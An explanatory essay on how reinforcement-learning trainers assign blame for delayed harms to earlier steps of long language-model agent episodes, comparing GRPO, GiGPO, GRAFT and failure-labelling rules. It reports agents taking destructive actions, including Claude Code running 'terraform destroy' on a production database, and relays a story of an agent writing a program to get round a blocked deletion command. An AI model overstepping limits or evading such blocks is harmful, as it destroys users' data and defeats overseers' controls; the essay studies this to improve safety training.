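# Attributing Delayed Harms to Their Causal Steps in Long Language-Model Agent Episodes

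## How can an agent's early action cause harm many steps later?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out a task by operating other software. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or query a database. The software returns a result, which the model reads before writing the next command. These agents now edit code, administer servers and move data, often over dozens of commands. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of training methods, Zhang (2026) puts typical runs at from 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64.

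In a long run, damage can appear well after the mistake that caused it. For example, an agent might change a setting with no visible effect, and much later a routine operation might read that setting and delete the wrong files. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a real case in which a coding model tried to point the variable that holds the location of a user's home folder at a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

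A later step can also break innocent early work. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a 3D lighting tool on one version of a graphics driver and later plans to install a newer version to train a model. The installation command looks ordinary, but the newer driver would disable a component that the lighting tool needs. *JANUS* also reports an attack success rate of 84% for an agent with no safety filter on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of risk awareness in long computer tasks. The benchmark includes both adversarial and innocent instructions, so this figure is not a rate of honest mistakes.

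Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. They let the agent attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score usually arrives once, at the end of an attempt. Researchers call the problem of deciding which of the dozens of commands deserve credit or blame for that score the credit assignment problem.

### Episodes, policies and advantages

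An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the final check. Each step in an episode is one action by the agent, usually a tool call (a command to another program), together with the observation that comes back. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which samples its next action from probabilities. In the same situation, it may edit a file carefully nine times and carelessly the tenth. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's numerical parameters.

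A reward is a number that scores what happened. An end-of-episode penalty is a negative reward given once, after the episode, because a check found harm. Developers use similar safety signals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data, and describes a training exercise in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The model received a positive reward if it did not revert the user's changes during the run.

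Most reinforcement learning for language models relies on policy-gradient methods, which share one rule. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives it in essentially this form, for an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. For an agent, the situation includes the instruction, everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the state of the environment, part of which the agent cannot see. The factor with the $\nabla$ sign is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely, and $A_t$ is a number that weights the move. At each step of the episode,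 the update makes the action more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative, and a larger weight produces a larger change.

The weight $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turns out, on average, than what the policy usually does in the same situation. Because the comparison is within the same situation, an action does not get a negative advantage just because the situation is bad. If an agent has already ruined a configuration and then lists the contents of a folder, the listing has an advantage of zero because it does not change how the episode will end. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its online course on reinforcement learning, explains that training should reinforce actions only for their consequences and make no adjustment when a result matches expectation.

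The trainer cannot observe the advantage of each step directly, and must estimate twenty or a hundred advantages from one episode and its final number. Several popular algorithms avoid this problem by uniform spreading, which gives every step the same advantage, computed from the final result.

### A server clean-up in 20 steps

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a company's server in a 20-step episode. At step 4 it edits the configuration file that specifies which data the cleanup program may delete. The edit is correct in 75% of episodes, but in the other 25% the agent writes a deletion pattern so broad that it also matches customer data. The edit itself deletes nothing, and steps 5 to 16 are ordinary work.

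At step 17 the agent runs the cleanup. In 20% of cases it first does a dry run, in which the program lists what it would delete but deletes nothing. If the configuration is faulty, the agent sees the mistake in the list and repairs it. The cleanup therefore destroys customer data only if the agent made the bad edit and skipped the dry run. After step 20, a check scores the episode −1 if the customer data are missing and 0 otherwise.

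A prefix is the part of an episode up to a given step, and its harm probability is the chance that the episode ends in harm if the agent continues from there. At the start, the harm probability is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The only reward in this example is −1 for harm, so the average reward from any point is the negative of the harm probability. The advantage of an action is therefore the harm probability before it minus the harm probability after it.

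| Point in the episode | Share of episodes that reach it | Harm probability | Advantage of the action just taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0.2 | none yet |
| Step 4, correct edit | 75% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Step 4, bad edit | 25% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Step 17, direct run after the bad edit | 20% | 1 | −0.2 |
| Step 17, dry run after the bad edit | 5% | 0 | +0.8 |

The bad edit's advantage is three times as negative as that of the command that deleted the data. By step 17, harm was already likely, and this policy runs the cleanup directly four times out of five, so the direct run raises the probability of harm only a little. Steps 5 to 16 don't change the probability of harm, so their advantage is zero. After a correct edit, the choice between a direct run and a dry run makes no difference either.

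Step 4 is the causal step, the earlier action that made the harm likely. Step 17 is the harm step, when the damage is done. Under other definitions of a cause, the causal step may be a different step. To penalise this agent correctly, a trainer would need the last column of the table, but the trainer has only a transcript and a score of −1.

### The loss of a course database

A similar accident happened on 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to operate Terraform, which creates and removes cloud servers, networks and databases according to configuration files.

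*Purpose of Terraform State* explains that HashiCorp's Terraform uses a state file to map its configuration to real objects on the remote system, and by default stores that file in the folder where the user runs Terraform. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* explains that the command `terraform destroy` removes every resource recorded in the state file and leaves other resources running. The same command can therefore do little or cause serious damage, depending on which state file is in the folder.

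Grigorev told the story in a post on his newsletter, alexeyondata, under the title *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. With his own steps separated from the agent's, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. Grigorev decided to put a new website into the Terraform project that already ran his course platform, to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude advised a separate project, and he overruled it.
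2. Grigorev began the work at about 10 pm on a new laptop. He had forgotten that the state file was still on his old one.
3. Claude ran Terraform without the state file. Terraform registered no existing systems and began creating about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. He had switched off permission requests, so the creation was under way before he had taken in the number. He stopped it.
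4. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the new duplicates and not to touch production, the live system. Claude started removing them.
5. Grigorev fetched an archive of his old Terraform folder, with the production state file inside, and pointed Claude to it. He thought the deletion had finished, and did not check.
6. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
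7. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as simpler than removing the remaining items individually. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.
8. Claude ran the command at about 11 pm. It deleted the database, the network and the servers of the course platform, along with the automatic backups.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the database, had a backup that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored the database about 24 hours later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* records the case.

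The harm step is the eighth. But if Claude had run `terraform destroy` before unpacking the archive, the state file would have contained only the duplicates, and the command would have done what both parties wanted. Unpacking the archive corresponds to the bad edit in the server example. It was an ordinary file operation that damaged nothing by itself but changed what a later command would do. Checking the list of resources before destroying them would have served the same purpose as the dry run.

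The real case is messier than the invented one because some of its steps were human. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, traces the root cause to a small setup mistake Grigorev made on the new laptop. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev also accepts responsibility and declines to blame Claude, saying his error was to mention the archive before verifying that the cleanup was over. This seems a fair account of responsibility, but it is of limited use for training, because the policy-gradient rule changes only the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the user's actions are part of the situation the agent responds to. A trainer who recreated the incident as a training task would keep Grigorev's forgetfulness fixed, and could work on Claude's decision to unpack one state file over another or its decision to run a destructive command without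 inspecting the new state.

### Why a trainer needs the causal step

If the trainer of the server agent puts the whole penalty on step 17, because that command deleted the data, the agent will do more dry runs after a bad edit. This helps, but the agent will still make the bad edit in 25% of episodes and rely on the dry run to catch it. If an episode ends before the cleanup, the faulty configuration stays on the server, where a scheduled job or an engineer could run it. The agent may also learn to avoid the command altogether, which would make it worse at its job, because in three quarters of episodes running the command directly is harmless and is exactly what the user asked for.

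Grigorev relays a second-hand story that suggests the same thing. Someone had blocked a coding agent from using the standard deletion command, and the agent wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. The block was a command filter and involved no training, so the story is only an illustration, but it shows that blocking the last command does little to change the decisions that led to it.

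Penalising every step makes the opposite error, because it also discourages harmless steps. In a harmful run of the server task, it penalises the bad edit and the direct run, but also eighteen harmless steps such as reading logs and measuring disk use. In Zhang's example, dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong tool call that came before them at turn 3. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the final outcome is a coarse and delayed signal, while individual actions contribute very unequally. The same problem affects the training of safety monitors, the models that watch an agent and decide whether to stop it. *StepSafe* (2026) notes that a reward for the whole run penalises a monitor's correct decision to allow an early, harmless step if the monitor misses something later. Undeserved penalties can cancel out over many episodes, but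 until they do, the agent learns to avoid useful work along with the mistake.

To attribute a delayed harm to particular steps, a trainer has to estimate how much each step changed the probability of harm. Zhang distinguishes replay from a restored environment, which measures an action's effect under stated conditions, from less demanding substitutes, which remain proxies until checked against such a measurement. Four kinds of method are in use or under study. Sandbox replay restores a copy of the environment at an earlier step (a fork), runs the agent from there to the end several times, and counts how many runs end in harm. Hindsight estimates compare an action's probability given the known outcome with its ordinary probability under the policy. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts them to language-model agents. A learned safety critic is a separate model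 that scores the risk of a step or a prefix, much as the critic in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) predicts from each prefix whether the agent will complete its task. A transcript judge is a language model that reads the record of a finished episode and identifies the step at fault.

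## What happens when one penalty is spread evenly over every step?

The best-known form of uniform spreading is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics problems. Earlier methods judged each action against a trained critic's prediction of how the attempt would end. GRPO needs no critic, because it compares several attempts at the same task with one another. For an agent it works like this:

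1. The agent attempts the same task $N$ times from the same starting state, which gives a group of $N$ episodes.
2. A check gives each episode $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from $R_i$ and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.
4. The trainer enters the result in the policy-gradient rule as the advantage of every step of episode $i$.

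As a formula, the advantage of step $t$ in episode $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

The step number $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) differentiated GRPO's full objective, which also limits how far one update can move the policy. They found that the same number scales the update at every step of a fresh episode.

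This procedure is sensible for a maths answer. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a whole answer counts as one action, all $N$ actions start from the same question, so the group average is a fair estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that question. Agent episodes also start from the same state, but they then diverge. By step 10 of the server clean-up, some episodes have a faulty configuration and others don't, so the group average is not a fair estimate for either set.

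### Eight runs of the server clean-up

Suppose the trainer runs the server task eight times, and three episodes contain the bad edit. A dry run catches it in one, so two episodes end in harm. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Episodes | Edit at step 4 | Cleanup at step 17 | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | bad | direct run | −1 | −1.73 |
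| 1 | bad | dry run and repair | 0 | +0.58 |
| 5 | correct | either | 0 | +0.58 |

The update adds up these numbers for each action. If all eight episodes begin by measuring disk use, the total for that action is 2 × (−1.73) + 6 × 0.58 = 0, so training doesn't change how likely it is. The total for the bad edit is 2 × (−1.73) + 0.58 = −2.89, so it becomes less likely, even though the episode with the dry run contributes +0.58.

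But any harmless choice that the agent happened to make in only the same three episodes, such as sorting a file list by date instead of by name, also receives a total of −2.89. A harmless choice made only in the two harmed episodes receives −3.46, a larger penalty than the edit's. The eight rewards provide no way to distinguish such choices from the mistake. Twenty steps contain many small choices like these. A harmless choice that the agent makes half the time receives zero on average, but in a single group its total is typically about 1.4 above or below zero, half the size of the penalty on the bad edit.

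### Why the update is still right on average

The coincidences differ from group to group, and in the long run they cancel. Write $u_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Averaged over the actions the policy might choose in a situation $s$, this direction is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

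The probabilities always add up to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount, and $u_t$ therefore averages to zero. The average stays zero if the trainer multiplies $u_t$ by a number that doesn't depend on the action chosen.

A trainer can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the average update if the baseline doesn't depend on the action. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which depends slightly on the action because it includes the episode's own reward. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update by an eighth but doesn't change its direction. For a single task with a yes-or-no result, dividing by the standard deviation also changes only the length of the average update. A step whose choice makes no difference to the outcome contributes nothing to the average update.

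Several recent papers nevertheless call uniform credit biased. Yao and colleagues do, and *TAPO* (2026) defines "credit misassignment" as giving a useful tool call in a failed episode the same negative advantage as a useless one. The disagreement is mostly about whether "biased" describes the estimate of a step's advantage or the average change in the policy's preferences. A folder listing after the bad edit has a true advantage of zero, but uniform spreading gives it, before the division, an average of −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6. That estimate is wrong, and more data won't fix it. But every alternative to the listing also gets −0.6 on average, so uniform spreading adds noise to the policy's preferences in that situation without changing them on average.

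### How the noise grows with the length of the episode

Suppose that a fixed number of steps affect the outcome and that the agent also takes $n$ steps that don't. At each of those $n$ steps it makes a real choice, independent of the outcome, and $u_t$ has an average squared size of $\sigma^2$. If $A$ is the single number for the episode, these steps add $A\sum u_t$ to the update. The contributions of different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

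$$\text{variance from steps that don't matter} = n\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]$$

The useful part of the update does not depend on $n$. The noise grows with the square root of $n$, so the number of episodes needed to average it away grows in proportion to $n$. Dilution here means that the penalty on the bad edit stays the same size but becomes harder to distinguish from the noise.

In the server task, 18 of the 20 steps never affect the outcome. Suppose the model chooses between two harmless variants with equal probability at each of these steps, and each step has its own parameter. Suppose also that the trainer subtracts the exact average reward of −0.2 and does not rescale the result. The average push on the bad edit is then 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15 per episode. The noise at each harmless step has a standard deviation of 0.2, which combines to 0.85 over 18 steps. Averaging over about 32 episodes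 shrinks this noise to the size of the push. With 60 more harmless steps, that would take about 140 episodes. A real model shares its parameters between steps, so noise from reading logs can also disturb how it edits files.

Much of this noise comes from the baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a poor baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the best one, which is roughly the average reward from the current situation. GRPO instead uses the average from the start of the episode at every step. At steps 5 to 16 of the server task, the reward has a variance of 0.16 around that fixed baseline, but would have a variance of 0.04 around one that took account of the edit at step 4. So three quarters of the noise at those steps comes from ignoring the edit, and the rest comes from the chance of a dry run at step 17. *RTPO*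 (2026) describes the same two sources and warns that, when they dominate, an update may push a step in the wrong direction. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the fixed baseline and the best one can grow large as they allow more steps. In extreme cases, GRPO's baseline can produce more noise than using no baseline.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, prove a general version of the square-root law. They define decision density, $\rho$, as the share of steps at which the choice of action can change the final reward, and compare uniform spreading with an ideal method that knows every step's true advantage. Under their assumptions, the ideal method's signal-to-noise ratio exceeds that of uniform spreading by a factor that grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$ when routine steps are added. In the server task, an average of 1.25 of the 20 steps matter (the edit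 always, the cleanup only after a bad edit), so $\rho$ is 1/16 and $\rho^{-1/2}$ is 4. Episode length matters only through the number of routine steps, so uniform spreading would be at much less of a disadvantage in a long task full of real decisions.

They tested the law in an artificial maze of doors, where they could add routine steps without changing the decisions that counted. With 50 routine steps for each real decision, the ideal method had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of uniform spreading, compared with 2.3 times when there were no routine steps. The effect on learning was much smaller. Uniform spreading took about 2.1 times as many training steps as the ideal method to reach the same performance, and the two methods learned equally fast when there were no routine steps.

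The policy in that maze was a small neural network, and Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on language-model agents. They regard the law as an upper limit because an agent that does its routine steps almost the same way every time generates little noise in those steps, and a method that estimates advantages badly adds its own noise. In their extension to imperfect critics, the benefit of step-by-step credit is roughly $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ measures the noise from the critic's errors, so even a small error removes most of the gain when decisive steps are rare.

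### How often the shared number is wrong for the step

Measurements on agents come mainly from the benchmarks ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) classified the steps of agents early in ALFWorld training, with groups of eight and at most 50 steps per episode. GRPO penalised the roughly 22.0% of steps in failed episodes that brought the agent closer to its goal, and reinforced the roughly 65.3% of steps in successful episodes that did not.

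Ding and colleagues checked actions against a map of moves from successful episodes. In successful episodes by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 41.6% of actions on ALFWorld and 39.6% on WebShop were not valid moves on the map. In failed ALFWorld episodes, 93.1% of actions made no progress, which leaves far fewer useful steps than Cheng and colleagues counted. The two groups define progress differently, so the exact percentages are not very informative, but both find that many steps in successful episodes did not contribute to the success.

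Reinforcing those steps can do damage. Ding and colleagues took one clean ALFWorld episode and inserted four invalid actions into the agent's history, leaving the simulated house unchanged. Across 50 continuations from each version, the success rate was 82% with the clean history and 58% with the invalid actions added. This is a single hand-picked episode, but the large drop suggests that useless steps do harm beyond wasting time.

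### When harm is rare

A fifth of the server episodes end in harm. If the rate were 1% instead, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one harmed episode would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, the safety check gives every episode the same reward, so every advantage is zero. A separate reward for completing the task may still vary in those groups, but it carries no information about harm. Larger groups help but require running more episodes. With the 64 attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, about 47% of groups would contain a harmed episode.

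Dynamic sampling discards groups with identical rewards and draws new ones. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other training methods and finds that it helps agent training when combined with finer credit. Dynamic sampling avoids some empty updates, but the agent must still produce the discarded episodes. If 1% of episodes contain harm, the agent would have to run about 13 groups, or a little over 100 episodes, to produce one group with harm in it.

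A group that contains any harm usually contains only one harmed episode. In a group of eight, that episode gets −2.65 at every step, and the other seven get +0.38. Everything unique to the harmed episode takes the full penalty, and there is no second harmed episode to help separate the mistake from the coincidences. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because the penalty grows as harm becomes rarer. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, note that the division gives very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large updates. On several of their harder tasks, agents did better without the division.

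Harm can also be rare because a common mistake usually causes no harm. Suppose the server agent still makes the bad edit in 25% of episodes, but the cleanup destroys data after only 4% of bad edits instead of 80%. The harm rate is again 1%, and the advantage of the bad edit shrinks from −0.6 to −0.03. Under the assumptions of the noise calculation above, the trainer would need about 800 episodes instead of 32.

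### Why discounting penalises the wrong end

Many reinforcement-learning methods discount a reward by multiplying it by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step between the action and the reward. GRPO does not discount, and Jiang and colleagues note that a factor of 1 is typical when the reward comes only at the end. Discounting might seem better than an even spread because it gives more weight to the steps just before the result.

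Discounting is the wrong correction for delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the edit at step 4 gets about half the weight of the cleanup command 13 steps later, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. The edit's true advantage is three times as bad as the command's, so discounting gets the ratio wrong by a factor of about six. Over a gap of 100 steps, less than 1% of the penalty would reach the edit.

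Discounting also rewards the agent for postponing harm, because a later penalty counts for less than an early one. When the agent is rewarded for success, the same effect favours finishing sooner, which is often why discounting is used.

The unit of decay also matters. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one step may contain hundreds. A factor of 0.99 per token leaves under 1% of the credit after 500 tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this in methods that use a critic by decaying credit once per step, regardless of the step's length.

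Ding and colleagues instead put more of the penalty on earlier steps. In one failed ALFWorld episode, they returned to four different points, forbade the action the agent took there, and ran 50 continuations from each. The agent succeeded in 24% of continuations from the earliest point, 16% from the second, 10% from the third and 0% from the last. Their training method therefore weights each step's penalty by how many steps from there to the end make no progress. But this number never rises during the episode, so step 1 always gets at least as heavy a penalty as any later step. In the server task, steps 1 to 3 would each get at least as much blame as the bad edit.

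### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A fixed schedule of weights cannot identify the causal step, because a step's position is a poor guide to its effect. The trainer has to compare different actions in the same situation, most directly by sampling several continuations from every step of every episode. For one group of eight server episodes, that would take 8 × 20 × 7 = 1,120 extra continuations, and the estimates might still be poor. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) compared sampled estimates with known true advantages. With few samples and mixed outcomes, the estimates often had the wrong sign, and they consistently beat GRPO's constant number only from about 512 samples.

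Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks for comparisons in the episodes that the trainer already has. Agents that attempt the same task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from each repeated state, which it calls an anchor state, and compares what followed. The step term for an action taken from state $s$ is

$$A^{S}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}\{\text{returns of all actions taken from } s\}}{F}$$

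where $R_{i,t}$ is the discounted reward that followed the action, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO adds this term to GRPO's number for the whole episode. The extra arithmetic takes about half a second in a training round of six minutes.

If a state occurs only once, the average return for that state is the action's own return, so the step term is zero. When no state repeats, GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld training, fewer than 35% of groups contained only one action, partly because untrained agents wander in circles. A server with growing logs and changing timestamps, however, may never be in exactly the same state twice.

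With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO without the division raised success from 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. These gains depend a good deal on the baseline run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with plain GRPO and reached 72.2% on WebShop, more than GiGPO reached in the earlier paper, though the two papers report their averages differently. Their method, *SALT*, averages the credit of steps that several episodes share, which raised their GRPO results by 2.5 points on WebShop and 3.4 on ALFWorld. All these experiments rewarded task success, and none penalised harm.

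GiGPO also scores an action by the one continuation that happened to follow it. *AdaStep* (2026) shows the problem in a task that requires cooling an object, where GiGPO gives positive credit to cleaning the object because later actions complete the task. In the server group, it would also reward the bad edit that a dry run caught.

Two newer methods join all the episodes of a group into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. Cheng and colleagues' GraphGPO gives an action credit according to the shortest known route from the resulting state to the goal, even if that route runs through several episodes. This recovers useful steps from failed attempts, but it works poorly for safety. After the bad edit, the group contains one route to a safe ending, through the dry run. GraphGPO would therefore reduce the edit's credit only for the few extra steps of the repair,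 not for the 80% risk.

GRAFT, the method of Yao and colleagues, sets each state's value to the average result of the group's continuations from that state. It then credits each action with the change in value from one state to the next. With a single penalty at the end, this credit estimates the change in harm probability. Yao and colleagues prove that it has a lower average error than GRPO's or GiGPO's credit whenever some action could still lead to either outcome. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and exact state values, but a real group contains only a handful of episodes per state.

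The table applies the three methods to the eight server episodes. It leaves out discounting and division, shows only GiGPO's step term, and assumes the trainer recognises matching states perfectly.

| Action | True advantage | GRPO | GiGPO step term | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit, harm follows | −0.6 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Bad edit, dry run catches it | −0.6 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.42 |
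| Reading logs between a bad edit and harm | 0 | −0.75 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Reading logs after a correct edit | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct run after a bad edit | −0.2 | −0.75 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Dry run after a bad edit | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

GRAFT comes closest by a wide margin, and it finds the causal step with only eight episodes. Much of that result depends on the assumption about matching states. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a dilemma in how to match them. If the trainer matches states by what the agent currently sees, it compares actions that follow different histories. If it also requires the recent history to match, many steps have no match. In their training runs, 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps got no signal from such comparisons.

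A delayed harm makes the choice harder because the dangerous difference between states is often hidden. At step 10 of the server task, the log looks the same whether the configuration is sound or faulty. A trainer that matched states by the latest output would treat the two cases as the same state. The good and bad edits would then lead to states with the same value, so GRAFT would give the bad edit an advantage of zero, and the whole penalty would fall on the cleanup command at step 17.

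## Which earlier step counts as the cause?

A trainer who could inspect the configuration file would know that the edit at step 4 broke it, but would still need a rule for deciding whether that edit or the direct run at step 17 counts as the cause. Researchers who label agent failures use several such rules, which lead to different answers for this episode, partly because they serve different purposes.

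### Rules for labelling the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for identifying the main cause of each failure in Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures by teams of language-model agents. A mistaken action is a decisive error if the episode would succeed after replacing that action with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone, and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too. The earliest decisive error is the main cause. In the server episode, either correcting the edit or replacing the direct run with a dry run prevents the harm, so the cause under this rule is step 4, the earlier of the two.

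This rule depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Taken literally, it implies that fixing a misspelt folder name at step 2 would also prevent the harm, because the rule corrects the later steps too. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistakes were serious, and the three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that checks each action before the agent carries it out. They label the first hazard step, which is the earliest action that would itself cause a concrete hazardous outcome. An action that only looks unsafe does not count. The edit deletes nothing, so the first hazard step is step 17. Two people reviewed these labels on three benchmarks and agreed on the exact step in about 80% to 88% of cases. The rule suits a guard, which must stop the agent before the damage, but a trainer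 who followed it would never penalise the edit.

The annotation rules for *StepSafe* record three steps instead of one:

- The signal is the agent's first action that exposes preparation for the later unsafe act.
- The boundary is the first action that is unsafe in itself, which includes materially enabling the harm.
- The harm is the first action that does irreversible damage.

The bad edit materially enables the deletion, so the signal and the boundary are both at step 4 and the harm is at step 17. A cautious annotator might treat the edit as only a signal and put the boundary at step 17, along with the harm. The main text of *StepSafe* also describes the third landmark as the last step at which an intervention still prevents the harm. If step 17 only scheduled the deletion and the agent could cancel it until step 19, the two descriptions would give different steps.

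In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) label the earliest recoverable step, meaning the first one where an intervention could plausibly prevent the later problem. This alone would allow step 1, since someone could have stopped the agent there, but they also require supporting evidence in the transcript, which moves the label to step 4. They also label episodes that end well, and found faulty conduct in 9.33% of the 31,135 episodes that passed the task's final check. A bad edit that a dry run caught could therefore qualify, whereas the Who&When rule applies only to failures.

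Under other rules, the cause is the step that makes failure certain. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action that puts the system in a state from which it inevitably fails, and *EmbodiedLab* (2026) uses a similar rule for laboratory robots. After the bad edit, a dry run can still save the data, so under these rules the cause is step 17.

The rules also give different answers for Grigorev's database. Claude's earliest correctable mistake was arguably running Terraform without the state file, at step 3 of that account. Unpacking the archive at step 6 made `terraform destroy` dangerous, and Claude's first hazardous action was running that command at step 8.

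### Measuring how much each step raised the risk

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace the judgement about mistakes with a probability. They define the prefix value as the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with its remaining steps. For harm, the corresponding quantity is the harm probability:

$$H(h_t) = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ B - t \text{ steps left}]$$

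Here $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps, $\pi$ is the policy and $B$ is the maximum number of steps. A trainer can estimate $H$ by sandbox replay. The rise in harm probability at step $t$ corresponds to what Shen and colleagues call the value drop:

$$\delta_t = H(h_t) - H(h_{t-1})$$

In a deterministic environment, where the action fully determines what comes next, this rise is the action's advantage with the sign reversed:

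$$A(h_{t-1}, a_t) = -H(h_t) + H(h_{t-1}) = -\delta_t$$

In an environment with some randomness, the rise also includes luck. Suppose the cleanup program crashes harmlessly half the time. After a bad edit, the probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Choosing the direct run raises it to 0.5, and it rises to 1 if the program doesn't crash. Of the total rise of 0.6 at step 17, 0.1 comes from the agent's choice and 0.5 from luck.

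When a trainer adds up the rises over a whole episode, every intermediate value cancels. In the original server example, a harmed episode of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t = H(h_T) - H(h_0) = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

Each step's responsibility share is its fraction of this total, $\rho_t = \delta_t / (1 - H(h_0))$. The bad edit contributes 0.6 of the 0.8, or 75%, and the direct run contributes 0.2, or 25%. The other 18 steps contribute nothing. If a dry run catches the bad edit, the changes are +0.6 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. The edit's change is +0.6 in both this near miss and the harmed episode, so a trainer can learn from both.

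Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in value the decisive step. When we track harm instead of value, the decisive step is the one with the largest rise, which in the server episode is the edit. They call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The server episode is a cliff. An agent that loosened ten permissions, each adding a little risk, would show erosion. A trainer who penalised only the worst of those ten steps would miss most of the problem, so knowing each step's share of the total is more useful than a single label.

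The point of no return is the first step after which the chance of avoiding harm stays below a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$t_{\text{pnr}} = \min\{t : 1 - H(h_s) \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } s \ge t\}$$

Shen and colleagues set the threshold $\varepsilon$ to 0.15. Because they estimate the probability from a limited number of runs, they require the upper end of its confidence interval to be below $\varepsilon$. After the bad edit, the agent still has a 20% chance of avoiding harm, which is above the threshold, so the point of no return is step 17. If the agent did a dry run only 10% of the time, the point of no return would be step 4.

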